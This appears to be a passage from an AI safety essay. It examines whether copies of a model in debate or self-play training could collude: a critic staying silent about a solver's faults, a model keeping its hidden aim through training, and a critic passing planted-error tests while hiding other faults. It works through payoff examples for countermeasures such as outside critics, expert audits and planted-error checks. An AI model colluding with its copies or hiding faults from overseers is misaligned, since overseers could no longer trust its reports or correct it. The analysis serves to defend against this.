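Separate programs have learned to collude without being told to. In simulations published in 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let simple learning algorithms set prices for competing firms. Each algorithm's reward was its own firm's profit, and the algorithms couldn't communicate. They still learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one firm cut its price, its rival did too, and both then gradually returned to the higher level.

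Repeated play makes this possible. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a round if both charge a high price and 5 if both charge a low one. A firm that undercuts its rival earns 15 that round, but both charge the low price from then on. The firm gains 5 now and loses 5 in every later round. If each round counts at least half as much as the one before it, undercutting doesn't pay.

The pricing algorithms therefore give two reasons to doubt the replies to the rigging argument. They colluded without sharing any weights, so separate weights don't rule out collusion. High prices also survived even though the algorithms tried price cuts while they were learning. In a repeated game, a player that tries betraying the other can learn that it gains nothing by doing so.

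DeepMind's debate differs from this market in two ways. The rewards always add up to 1, so no outcome is better for both players. Each debate also stands alone, so a solver can't punish a critic later for reporting a fault. A company could lose both protections in a long software project if the solver and critic remember earlier rounds and share a reward for finishing on time. Scoring the critic separately on each change, with no bonus for the project's success, would preserve both protections.

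### Opponents and verdicts from outside

A company can make a pact less useful by sometimes replacing the critic with one from another developer. In the payoff example, when the usual critic stays silent, faulty work wins approval 90% of the time and sound work 85%. When an outside critic names a specific fault, faulty work wins approval 20% of the time and sound work 80%. Suppose the outside critic takes part in 10% of debates, and the solver can't tell which ones. Faulty work then wins approval 83% of the time and sound work 84.5%, so training favours sound work again. The two rates are equal when the outside critic takes part in just under 8% of debates.

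This works only if the outside critic recognises enough of these faults. If it recognises just one in ten, the solver would get more reward from faulty work even if the critic took part in every debate. DeepMind's early tests with untrained critics also suggest that using varied critics doesn't replace training them. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from learning to attack better, harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak but barely changed on HarmBench. A mixture of outside critics and critics that keep learning therefore seems better than either alone.

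Expert verdicts can overcome the sampling problem more directly. Suppose experts audit 500 code changes that passed without an objection. Ten contain a fault that the critic should have reported, and the experts find six of them. The company can fine-tune the critic on the experts' six written criticisms instead of waiting for it to break the pact by itself, which would probably take hundreds of thousands of attempts if q is one in a million.

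Repeating the debate doesn't replace these audits. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* suggests debating especially important outputs several times and using them only if they pass every time. If each debate has an independent 50% chance of exposing a fault, only about 3% of faults get through five debates. But if the copies collude, the debates aren't independent, and the fault gets through all five.

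### Whether "always" is justified

A model can keep a game against itself rigged throughout training only if its copies share an aim and recognise when to cooperate, the critic almost never reports a fault it should hide, and outside verdicts fail to expose the collusion. Self-play guarantees none of these conditions. In DeepMind's runs, the critic objected too much instead of hiding faults.

The claim that a model can sometimes rig a game against itself is harder to dismiss. None of these self-play experiments began with a model trying to protect a hidden aim it had developed, so they can't show how one would respond to training. The sampling calculation gives a clear way for such a model to succeed.

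A company can check for this danger before training by giving the critic many planted errors and counting how often it reports them. If it reports 80%, training will have plenty of honest criticism of such faults to reinforce. If it reports none in 3,000 attempts, q could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 or practically zero, and the company shouldn't rely on self-play to find out which. A high score isn't complete proof that the danger is absent, because a critic that recognised the test could report the planted errors and no others.
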